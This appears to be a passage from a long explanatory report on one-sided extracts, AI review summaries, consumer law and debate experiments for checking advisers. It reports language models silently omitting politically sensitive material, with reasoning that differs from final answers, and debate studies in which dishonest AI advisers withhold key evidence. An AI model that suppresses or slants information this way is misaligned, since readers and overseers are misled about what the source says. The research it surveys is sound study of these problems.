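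David Holtz of Columbia Business School discussed the study at the FTC conference where Quan and Shen presented it. In the slides for that talk, *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, Holtz (2026) called the result striking but asked whether it would hold with other measures of sentiment. Holtz also objected that one website and one summarising system cannot support a general claim about AI, and suggested trying other models and instructions. (Holtz disclosed a paid part-time research post at OpenAI.) Quan and Shen themselves list the single platform and the reliance on VADER as limitations.

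Some early summaries on Amazon had the opposite fault and exaggerated complaints. The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023), a Bloomberg report, described a summary of Penn tennis balls that said some reviewers were disappointed with the smell. The balls had more than 4,300 ratings, averaging 4.7 stars, and only seven reviews mentioned an odour. In another summary, about a third of the text concerned mixed opinions on ease of use, although only four reviews could be read as critical of it. These examples show that a summary can distort reviews by giving a rare complaint the same space as common praise, but they are three years old and a journalist picked them, so they don't show how Amazon's summaries lean on average.

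### How sellers can influence a summary

A seller who cannot edit a site's summary may still be able to change the reviews it draws on. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, a preliminary draft, argue that Amazon's method gives fake reviews extra weight. Based on an account by Amazon's engineers, they describe it in three steps:

1. Software finds the keywords that customers mention most often, such as "battery life".
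2. It rates the tone of the reviews that mention those keywords, and ignores the rest.
3. A small language model writes a paragraph from the results.

Someone paid to praise an unfamiliar product tends to mention general merits, while a real customer is more likely to describe something particular. The sample review's five-week wait for a new lid, for example, probably wouldn't match any common keyword. Zhai and Ching found that fake reviews mentioned more of the common themes than authentic ones did. Products that were more likely to have fake reviews also got more positive summaries than other products with similar ratings. They measured this with GPT-4.1 and another language model rather than with VADER.

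They then looked at sales after Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023. Products with low grades from RateBud, a service that rates how credible a product's reviews are, improved their sales rank by about 20% on average. The sales rank of products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely buys fake reviews, worsened by about 10%. Sellers who buy reviews may differ from Amazon in other ways, such as how much they advertise, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. The study doesn't show that anyone wrote fake reviews to influence the summaries, but a seller who did would benefit from the method.

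### Do the summaries sell more?

In the UC San Diego purchase test, people read examples chosen for extreme changes of tone, then said what they would buy without actually buying anything. Studies of real shoppers have had more mixed results.

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. AI summaries increased the purchase rate, and users spent less time reading detailed reviews and looked at more hotels instead. But users preferred objective, concise summaries, which suggests that praise alone does not explain the increase in purchases.

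Wang and Wang (2025), in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, found that summaries also increased purchases on Amazon. They followed 3,781 products from February 2023 to February 2024 using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over time. The effect was stronger for products with higher ratings. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because Amazon, not the researchers, decided which products got summaries.

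Neither study shows how much a positive slant adds to sales. A summary might increase sales because it is flattering or because it saves time. To separate these effects, researchers need to show some shoppers a balanced summary and others a positive one.

Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, did this with 152,634 users of a car-sales website in Asia between November 2024 and August 2025. Some users saw no summary. The others saw either a balanced summary of strengths and weaknesses or one that listed only strengths. The label attributed the summary to AI, to a human editor, or to no one. The table shows how many dealer appointments and purchases resulted per 10,000 pairings of a user with a car.

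| Summary | Label | Appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 249 | 9 |
| Balanced | None | 251 | 10 |
| Balanced | Human editor | 241 | 14 |
| Balanced | AI | 297 | 5 |
| Strengths only | None | 270 | 12 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 270 | 16 |
| Strengths only | AI | 247 | 12 |

Without a label, leaving out the weaknesses brought a few more people to the dealer, but the difference in purchases was small enough to be chance. With an AI label, the balanced summary led to the most appointments and the fewest purchases, and leaving out the weaknesses raised purchases from 5 to 12.

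Choi and colleagues think people trust AI to have processed many reviews, which makes the strengths seem worth investigating but also makes the weaknesses seem widespread. Weaknesses that seem widespread matter more when buyers are about to spend an average of $62,000. The effect was stronger for cars with more reviews, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not report asking buyers what they thought.

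Holtz objected that with so many groups to compare, some differences will look significant by chance, and that the analysis did not fully allow for many users looking at the same cars. Holtz also doubted that a pattern found in a couple of the groups was a general effect. Purchases were also rare. Each group that saw a summary bought between 38 and 110 cars in total, so the most surprising result is based on a few dozen sales.

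Sellers therefore have less reason to hide weaknesses than it might seem, at least for expensive goods and unlabelled summaries. Some sites still publish summaries that include only positive points, and Choi and colleagues give the car dealer CarMax and the electronics shop Newegg as examples. Chaudhari and Mattukoyya proposed something similar for prospective buyers, but these examples don't show that CarMax or Newegg gives its staff a separate, critical version.

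### Hiding something that anyone can look up

A shop can hide complaints by never publishing them. In January 2022 the clothing retailer Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million to settle FTC allegations that it had kept reviews with fewer than four stars off its website.

When a summary leaves out complaints, the reviews containing them stay on the page, so the company can truthfully say that it has deleted nothing. But the shopper has to think to look for them, and a fluent summary gives no sign that anything is missing.

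The hotels in Quan and Shen's study had an average of 107 reviews each. Suppose that three of a hotel's 107 reviews mention bedbugs and the summary does not. A traveller who reads ten reviews at random has a 26% chance of finding at least one of the three:

1 − (97 × 96 × 95) / (107 × 106 × 105) = 0.26

If the summary leads the traveller to read only two reviews, the chance falls to 6%. The Trip.com experiment suggests that summaries do lead people to read fewer reviews.

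A program that looks for common themes, as Amazon's does, can easily miss rare complaints, even serious ones. Amazon lets shoppers tap a feature such as "ease of use" to find the reviews that mention it. This helps them check a complaint in the summary, like the smell of the tennis balls, but is less useful for problems the software hasn't listed.

The position of the summary also matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants gave their opinion of each product after reading its description, then after reading either an AI summary or customer reviews, and again after reading the other. The researchers used real Amazon summaries and versions that reversed their meaning but kept the sentence structure. For example, praise for a camera's picture quality became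 concern about it.

Negative summaries changed people's opinions more than positive ones did. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. A summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews, but the reviews had about the same influence in either order. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them.

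Genuine reviews can therefore correct a misleading summary for shoppers who read them. However, every participant saw both the summary and the reviews. On a real site, the summary usually sits above the reviews, and many shoppers may never scroll down to them.

Summaries may also affect what people write. *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied reviews after TripAdvisor introduced AI summaries, using Expedia reviews of matched hotels for comparison. Strongly negative reviews fell the most, particularly for lower-status hotels, and inexperienced reviewers began to imitate the summaries. If unhappy guests stop writing because the summary seems to have covered everything, the next summary will have fewer complaints to report, even though nobody has deleted any.

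### What language models leave out about politics

Most research on political omissions tests how models answer questions using what they learned in training, so there is little evidence about what they omit when summarizing a text that the user has supplied.

R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed signs of censorship when researchers asked it direct questions on sensitive subjects. *R1dacted* (2025) also tested R1 on summarising and translating texts, and found no evidence of censorship in either task. The texts were 1,965 Chinese-language articles, which GPT-4o had first translated into English, and 55 English Wikipedia pages on similar subjects.

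That is reassuring for someone who wants a summary of a sensitive article, but it comes from one model from early 2025. Omissions are also harder to detect than refusals. A summary of an article about a protest could describe the crowd and the speeches, leave out the arrests, and look complete to anyone who had not read the article.

Such omissions do occur in answers to questions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics, and the model returned an error or an empty response for only 12. But the reasoning it wrote before answering often differed from its final answer, especially on prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or called for collective action. The final answers tended to replace words about facts, transparency and governance with language closer to official positions.

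Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer is much like comparing a source with its summary. It shows that the model produced relevant material and then left it out, which is stronger evidence of suppression than a missing fact alone. It doesn't show why the model left the material out. Training might have taught it to avoid certain subjects, or the final answer might have been shorter and more cautious.

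Non-Chinese models also omit information selectively. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) measured how often models left accusations or praise out of their descriptions of political figures. In one set of results, the omission rate for accusations against US figures ranged from 2.7% for the Chinese model Qwen to 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.2. For Chinese figures, it was 0% for DeepSeek and 5.3% for both Claude and GPT-4o. The rates for Chinese figures are probably based on very few cases, because they are all multiples of about 5.3%, or one in 19. These results are weak evidence of which model is the most biased, but they do show that a model's nationality is a poor guide to what it will leave out.

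Outright refusals follow a clearer pattern. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found that models from China refused more political questions than other models did, and that the difference was smaller for less sensitive questions. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English. The study suggests that government rules may be an important cause, but it did not test this directly. Users can see a refusal and turn to another source, but they may not realise when a smooth answer is incomplete.

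### What consumer law covers

Consumer law is fairly clear about quotations cut to flatter a product and about shops that hide bad reviews, but it is less clear about AI summaries that favour praise by accident.

The US rule against distorting a customer's opinion by quoting it out of context comes from the FTC's endorsement guides. This part of the guides was unchanged as of June 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The guides apply to more than paid advertisements. For example, a customer's review on a manufacturer's website becomes an endorsement if the manufacturer features it on the homepage. An advertising agency can also be liable for an endorsement that it knew or should have known was misleading.

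A company can quote each customer fairly and still mislead readers by choosing customers with unusual results. Under the FTC's guides, testimonials about a product's main benefits usually imply that other buyers can expect similar results. The FTC tested advertisements with clear disclaimers, such as "Results not typical", and found that the disclaimers did not adequately correct this impression. It recommends stating the typical result instead.

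The guides explain how the FTC interprets the law, while its 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials allows courts to fine companies for knowing violations. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) gives the maximum as $53,088 per violation. The rule bans testimonials that materially misrepresent a customer's experience. FTC staff explain that "experience" means what happened when the person used the product, not their opinion of it. A company that printed only the favourable extract on its kettle box might therefore break the rule by leaving out the cracked hinge, but probably not by leaving out "I would not buy one for my parents". Omitting that opinion could still make the advertisement deceptive under the older, more general FTC Act.

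The rule also covers review suppression. A business may not imply that its review page shows most or all of the reviews it received if it has withheld some because they were negative. It may refuse reviews that are obscene, off-topic or apparently fake, as long as it treats positive and negative ones alike. A review counts as suppressed only if the site does not let people see it, so putting five-star reviews at the top or using only glowing reviews in an advertisement does not count as suppression. FTC staff warn that both practices could still break the FTC Act.

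Recent enforcement has concentrated on fabricated reviews. On 22 December 2025 the FTC announced warning letters to ten companies. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) reports that on the same day the FTC cancelled a settlement with an AI company over false reviews, finding that the company was not responsible for any. In May 2026 the US government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company. FTC lawyers allege that it created thousands of listings for non-existent repair firms and used invented five-star reviews to dilute real one-star reviews. The lawsuit does not concern overly favourable summaries of genuine reviews.

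The 2024 rule largely doesn't cover an AI summary that is slanted unintentionally. The reviews beneath the summary are still visible, so they are not suppressed. A paragraph that begins "Customers say" might count as a testimonial, but a business that publishes someone else's testimonial breaks the rule only if it knew or should have known it was false.

The endorsement guides may apply more broadly, because one provision depends on effects instead of intent. Advertisers who organise, publish or edit reviews of their products should not do so in a way that has "the effect of distorting" what consumers think. That could apply to a kettle maker whose website summarises its own reviews. It applies less clearly to TripAdvisor, since the hotels on the site are not TripAdvisor's products. Quan and Shen argue that AI summaries could also meet the FTC's general test for deception, which covers practices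 likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decision. That test doesn't require intent either, but the FTC would need better evidence of distortion than VADER scores.

UK law addresses the problem more directly. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned publishing reviews in a misleading way, such as by hiding negative ones or making positive ones more prominent. The ban also covers information derived from reviews, which seems to include AI summaries. Publishers must take reasonable steps to keep such misleading information off their sites, so a company that never checked its summaries could break the law even if it did not intend to slant them.

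The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misrepresenting consumer reviews in order to promote a product, and the introduction to its 2019 amendment gives the example of deleting negative reviews. This ban is a poor fit for a summary that is slanted by accident, because of the words "in order to promote". But the directive also bans misleading practices in general, regardless of intent, and that ban could apply if the summary was likely to change what a consumer bought.

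The EU's AI Act takes another approach by imposing transparency duties for AI-generated content, which Choi and colleagues date to August 2026. A label telling shoppers that software wrote a summary doesn't tell them what the summary left out, such as reports of bedbugs. In the car experiment, the AI label was followed by fewer purchases when the summary mentioned the weaknesses and made little difference when it left them out. If that result holds elsewhere, a labelling rule could give sellers a new reason to prefer summaries that contain only praise.

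## What can correct a one-sided extract?

Someone who suspects that an extract is one-sided can read the rest of the source, use software to compare the extract with the whole, or look for an opponent who has quoted the same source. In experiments, an opponent helps a good deal, provided readers can trust the quotations. But most extracts reach people who have no opposing extract to compare and little time to read the source. According to one line of economic theory, a suspicious enough reader may not need any help.

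### Why hiding bad news can fail

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them. Buyers in this model expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable, so he gains nothing by withholding it.

Suppose a laboratory scores a kettle from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely, and buyers will pay £10 per point. The maker can print the score on the box or leave it off, but cannot print a false one.

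1. If buyers assume that a kettle with no score is average, they will pay £30 for it. Makers with a 4 or a 5 will therefore print their scores and charge £40 or £50.
2. Buyers realise that a blank box now means a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so they offer £20. Makers with a 3 start to print their scores.
3. A blank box now means a 1 or a 2, so buyers offer £15, and makers with a 2 print theirs.
4. Only makers with a 1 have nothing to gain from printing, so a blank box tells buyers that the score is 1.

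Economists call this process unravelling. It works only if buyers know that the score exists, that the maker has it and that the maker wants them to think well of the kettle. Printing the score must also cost next to nothing, and buyers must work through the reasoning.

The result changes if even one assumption fails. Suppose half of all kettles have never been tested, and their makers cannot prove this. An untested kettle is worth £30 on average. A blank box now means either an untested kettle or a low score, so buyers will pay about £25.70 for a kettle with a blank box. Makers whose kettles scored 3 or more still print their scores, but those whose kettles scored 1 or 2 can leave the box blank and sell kettles worth £10 and £20 for about £25.70.

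Readers of extracts are usually in this second position. A shopper who sees only the favourable extract of the sample review doesn't know whether the reviewer mentioned the handle. If the shopper treated every missing topic as bad news, they would also distrust the faithful extract, because it leaves out the kettle's looks.

### What an opponent adds

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a sophisticated decision-maker who understands the issue and the parties' motives may not need competition. For someone less sophisticated or less well informed, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

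The kettle example shows why opposed interests help. Suppose a naive buyer always assumes that a blank box means a 3, and a rival company also has the laboratory's report. The maker will publish the score if it is a 4 or a 5, and the rival will publish it if it is a 1 or a 2. If it is a 3, the buyer will assume the right score even if nobody publishes it. The buyer therefore always ends up with the right score without thinking about anyone's motives.

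A rival company can't correct a one-sided extract if it doesn't have the report. It also has little reason to do so if both companies want to hide the same thing, such as hot handles on their kettles.

When the source is a whole document, opponents may also need to answer each other. Even together, the favourable and hostile extracts of the sample review omit that the new lid has worked perfectly. The favourable side had no reason to mention the lid until the hostile side brought up the cracked hinge.

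### Experiments with arguments on both sides

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 14 freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, a writer had to support one of two answers, whether or not it was correct. The writer chose one to three snippets from the story, each up to 250 characters, and wrote an argument of up to 500 characters. Writers earned a bonus whenever a reader picked their answer.

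Another 194 people then had 90 seconds per question to look at the material. They saw either the story alone, the story with the snippets for both answers, or the story with the snippets and the arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the snippets. Adding the arguments brought no clear improvement, and a quarter of the people who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

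At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 360 words in 90 seconds, or 7% of such a story, so being free to read the rest is not much use. The snippets showed people where to look, and clicking on one took them to its place in the story.

The writers had worked independently, so neither side could answer the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a second round, in which new writers attacked the original arguments and supplied more snippets. This time, 16 readers who had done well in a trial had up to five minutes for each judgement.

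Readers who saw only the snippets chose the right answer 74.8% of the time after each round. Those who also saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the first round and 72.2% after the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In another version, the scoring encouraged readers to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. After both rounds, they chose a wrong answer 13.7% of the time without the arguments and 13.3% with them.

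These experiments are evidence against the usefulness of arguments, but not against the usefulness of opposing selectors. Every reader in the second study saw snippets from both sides, and such snippets helped readers in the first study.

### When readers cannot open the source

Adding an opposing adviser made a clearer difference when judges could not open the story. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges who heard from two opposing people were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for those who questioned a single adviser. The debates were about a third shorter than the single-adviser sessions and revealed an average of 3.5% of the story. Khan and colleagues, who used copies of GPT-4 Turbo as debaters, found that people were right 88% of the time with two-sided debates, ten percentage points higher than with a single adviser. In an earlier test of the same kind of question, people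 who could read the whole text scored 89%.

The judges' mistakes help explain the improvement. Judges who heard from a single adviser most often went wrong because a dishonest adviser had withheld key evidence. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, but may fail to. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study, the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly. Often the honest debater didn't use a line from the story that would have settled the question.

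An opponent therefore has to be competent. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 for both sides, judges were right about as often with one adviser (80%) as with two (78%). More than a third of the text GPT-4 quoted in debates was text it had already quoted.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the software was, with language models as judges. The judges' accuracy fell as lone advisers became more persuasive but rose as debaters did, because greater persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. If that pattern holds for newer models, having an opponent will matter more as models get better at arguing.

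Someone judging a question about a science-fiction story has no stake in the answer, but many readers of real extracts already hold an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. GPT-4o argued one side or both, citing scientific sources. Carro and colleagues also ran debates alongside their sessions with a single adviser. The debates again used little-known technologies, and there was no hidden text to quote.

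The table shows how often people in the four studies gave the right answer.

| Study | Who argued | What supported the arguments | One adviser | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Verified quotations | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Citations of scientific sources | 60% (61% before) | 70% (63% before) |
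| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No source text | 49% (51% before) | 58% (41% before) |

In the COVID-19 study, people who began with the right answer still had it only 49% of the time after a single adviser argued for the wrong one. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with one adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

The last row is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The people who saw debates started below the 50% they would have got by guessing, so they had more room to improve, and they finished only slightly above it. Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges. Debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

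Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with reading the source. The judges were all language models. On questions about an article, judges that read a debate did better than judges with no help, but not as well as judges that read the article.

Kenton and colleagues also warn that a lone adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline for comparison. In a more realistic version, where the adviser chose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at spotting a wrong choice, but slightly less likely to accept a right one.

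### What an exact match proves

Both studies of hidden stories depended on software that checked quotations. In Khan and colleagues' version, a debater put each quotation between special markers. The software labelled a quotation as verified if it exactly matched part of the story, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Of 16 human judges surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

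An exact match proves only that the words appear together in the source. Consider the five misleading cuts to the sample review in the earlier table. A matching tool would reject three of them:

- "I would buy one for my parents", which drops the "not"
- "Recommended to anyone", which drops the "it"
- "I bought this kettle for my parents", which joins two distant phrases.

But the tool would accept "It is good value" and "The handle still gets too hot to hold". Those quotations stop early instead of skipping words in the middle, so every word matches. It would also accept "I would not buy one", although the reviewer was talking only about buying one for their parents.

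The tool can also miss that separate quotations have been joined. The BBC joined phrases from Donald Trump's speech into a 12-second clip. Each phrase would pass if the tool checked it separately, and the tool would flag the clip only if someone submitted all of it as a single quotation.

The website that Michael and colleagues built for their judges partly addressed this problem by listing the quotations in the order they appeared in the story. A tool could also show how far apart the quotations are, or print the sentences on either side of each one. A reader who saw Darwin's remark about the eye with the sentence after it would know that he had an answer. But neighbouring sentences don't help when the important qualification comes much later, as the kettle reviewer's comment about the handle does.

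### Penalties for distorting a card

In competitive debate, the other team is responsible for checking context and can read the unhighlighted text on each card. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's rules, an opponent who thinks that cuts or additions distort the source can formally accuse the debater. The judge then stops the round and examines the evidence, and the debater loses the round if the accusation is right, while the accuser loses if it is wrong.

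Debaters can make the same accusation about invented evidence and about "clipping", which is claiming to have read all the highlighted text aloud after skipping some of it. The rules also forbid "straw arguments", in which a debater presents a view as the author's own when the author described it only to refute it. Opponents of evolution have used Darwin's remark in this way.

The penalty for a failed accusation discourages reasonable complaints as well as frivolous ones. A debater with an even chance of winning the round gains by accusing an opponent only if the judge is more likely than not to agree. For a doubtful omission, it is safer to point out the missing words and argue that the card is weak, which the rules allow without a formal accusation.

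The rules work best against cuts within the card, because an opponent may not have the rest of the source.

### The rule of completeness

In US federal courts, when one party introduces all or part of a statement, Federal Rule of Evidence 106 lets the opposing party require the introduction of any other part, or any other statement, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time".

Rule 106 used to cover only written and recorded statements. Courts disagreed about whether the missing part had to satisfy the hearsay rule, which generally keeps out statements made outside court if a party offers them to prove what they say. An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 extended Rule 106 to unrecorded speech and allowed the missing part in despite a hearsay objection.

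The committee responsible for the amendment gave the example of a murder suspect who tells the police that he owned the murder weapon but sold it months before the killing. If the prosecution presents only the first half, the jury will think he admitted owning the weapon at the time of the crime. Before the amendment, some courts might have let the prosecution use the hearsay rule to keep out the second half.

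Rule 106 allows the missing words to be introduced at the same time as the extract, so jurors don't have to find them for themselves. Its original drafters worried that a correction later in the trial would not fully repair a misleading impression. The experiments on badly placed highlights support a similar worry, because students understood less even though they had the whole text in front of them.

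It doesn't require the whole document either, and a judge decides what is fair. It also relies on an opponent who knows what is missing and has a reason to object, and a shopper reading a kettle box has no such opponent.

### Comparing a summary's balance with its source

Software might help such readers notice a one-sided extract, as an opponent would, for example by comparing the balance of opinion in a summary with the balance in its source. In *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, Lei, Song and colleagues (2024) had a program score each sentence in a set of product reviews, and in summaries of those reviews, from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), then average the scores for each text. Several summarising programs exaggerated the majority view, so summaries of mostly positive reviews were even more positive than the reviews themselves.

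To correct this, they trained a small language model with rewards. After the model wrote a summary, it received a score:

R = αR_P + βR_C + γR_L

R_P measures balance as the negative of the gap between the summary's average and the source's, so it is highest when the two match. R_C measures how similar the summary's content is to the source's, and R_L measures how grammatical the summary is. The Greek letters are the weights given to each part. Without R_C and R_L, the model could get a high reward for a meaningless text with the right average.

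They also trained a version for political news, using groups of three articles about the same event from outlets with different leanings. In this version, 0 meant liberal and 1 meant conservative. The table shows the average gap between summary and source; a smaller gap is better.

| Who wrote the summary | Product reviews | Political news |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4 | 0.175 | 0.213 |
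| Small model before this training | 0.178 | 0.161 |
| Small model after this training | 0.153 | 0.139 |

The training reduced the gap by about 14% for both kinds of text. After training, the small model's summaries of political news matched their sources more closely than the human summaries did. GPT-4 is an old model, so the comparison with it is weak evidence about current models.

Like ExtEval's sentiment test, matching averages can miss an omission if a summary drops praise and complaints together. A point can also be important even if few reviews mention it. In the earlier example, three of a hotel's 107 reviews mentioned bedbugs. A strictly proportionate summary with ten points would give bedbugs 0.28 of a point, which in practice means leaving them out.

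Ordinary users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told models to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a summary that reflected those numbers. One of their measures compares the mix of opinions in the summary with the mix in the source, and a lower score is better. In one set of results, the prompt improved GPT-4o-mini's score from 30.8 to 27.3, but worsened GPT-4o's from 28.4 to 29.5 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 28.0 to 33.9.

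The prompt worked better when combined with an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4o-mini's score then fell from 30.2 to 25.9. Like the prompts tested at UC San Diego, this one helped some models and not others, so a user would have to test it on the model they use.

### Recognising a misleading omission

An omission is harder to spot without the source. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, collected 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated, mostly from politicians and social media. One post gave accurate figures for changes in poverty under Donald Trump and Joe Biden, but didn't mention the pandemic or the temporary relief programmes that had affected them.

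Of the messages with an identified method of misleading people, 17.6% relied mainly on omission or selective presentation, slightly more than the 16.1% that relied on fabricated or altered content.

Five language models then had to say how each message misled people, if it did. They saw the message and a short description of its setting, but not the fact-checkers' evidence. Yi scored each category with a measure called F1:

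F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the cases a model flags that are real, and recall is the share of the real cases that it flags. A model that finds half of the misleading omissions, and is right half the time when it flags one, scores 0.5. Claude Fable 5 had the best score for omission, 0.463, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.276 and Gemma 4 12B scored 0.090. Claude scored higher on exaggeration (0.647) and fabrication (0.634), which are more likely to leave signs in the message.

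The models also had trouble recognising fair messages. Claude again had the best F1 for messages that weren't misleading, at 0.393, although the collection included only 63 clear cases. Users would soon ignore a tool that regularly flagged fair summaries as misleading.

The same models were much better at predicting what a reader would conclude. Between 84% and 97% of their descriptions fully matched the reference answers. People had checked those answers, but a model had drafted them, which may have made them easier for other models to match.

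That ability suggests a more promising test for anyone who has the source. Yi describes another group's project, which compares what readers would conclude from a news story's headline and picture with what the full article supports. A summarising tool already has the full text, so it could make a similar comparison before showing its summary. For the favourable extract of the sample review, a model might predict that readers would expect a kettle with no serious faults, then find that the review contradicts this. This check would come closer to measuring faithfulness than an entailment test does.

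### Training models to treat opposed sides alike

Another approach is to give a model matching requests about opposite sides and compare the answers. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for and against each subject in a pair, such as socialism and capitalism. They looked for differences in treatment, such as caveats added to only one side. A model can slant a text just by changing the order of the facts. "His speech was received well, but it included controversial claims" sounds worse for the speaker than "His speech included controversial claims, but it was received well."

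The two measures were sentiment consistency, which is high when the model uses similar rhetoric for both sides, and helpfulness consistency, which is high when it gives a full answer to both. A model could do well on sentiment alone by hedging every answer, or on helpfulness alone by writing whatever propaganda the user wanted.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with separate rewards for the two measures. On prompts meant to improve sentiment consistency, the reward was a balance score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but useless answer received no reward.

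| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average of the models without this training. The comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because its training used the same list of manipulation techniques as the test. But different models did the scoring in training and in the test, and the trained model also improved on tests that other researchers designed.

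None of these prompts involved summarising a source. A model could also be consistent and still be unfaithful to its sources. If it removed every caveat from both a left-wing article and a right-wing one, it would treat the two sides alike but mislead the readers of both.

### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

A company could publish its rule for selecting quotations to reassure readers, but such a rule can hide cherry-picking, as Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. They studied explanations of automated decisions rather than extracts from documents, but both involve choosing from many true statements.

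A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed a decision. In one of their examples, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary job. Two of the true explanations are:

- She would have got the loan if she had been a man earning €28,000.
- She would have got the loan if she had been 31, with a permanent job and an income of €26,000.

The lender says it always gives the explanation with the fewest changes. That is the first one, which reveals that the model takes gender into account. To avoid revealing this, the lender can look at the options and then announce a different rule, such as giving the explanation closest to the applicant's actual situation. By one standard distance measure, the second explanation is slightly closer (1.025 compared with 1.044), so the lender can give that one and appear to have followed its rule exactly.

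The kettle's maker could do the same, saying that it quotes what reviewers write about speed, looks and value because shoppers ask about those most. The rule sounds reasonable, but applying it to the sample review produces the favourable extract word for word, so an auditor who checked the extract against the rule would find nothing wrong.

Checking more cases can help. In one of Hinns and colleagues' experiments, a provider secretly avoided explanations that involved sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to prefer explanations with the fewest changes. An auditor who checked the first ten cases would have found no conflicts with the stated rule, but one who checked the first 100 would have found eight. Random variation makes deliberate selection harder to detect, because rerunning the same software can change the explanations just as much.

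Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to detect cherry-picking afterwards. The kettle's maker would have to commit to a rule before reading the reviews and use it for every product. The company could no longer choose speed, looks and value because they suited this review, although it could still choose them in advance by guessing that few reviewers would complain about them.
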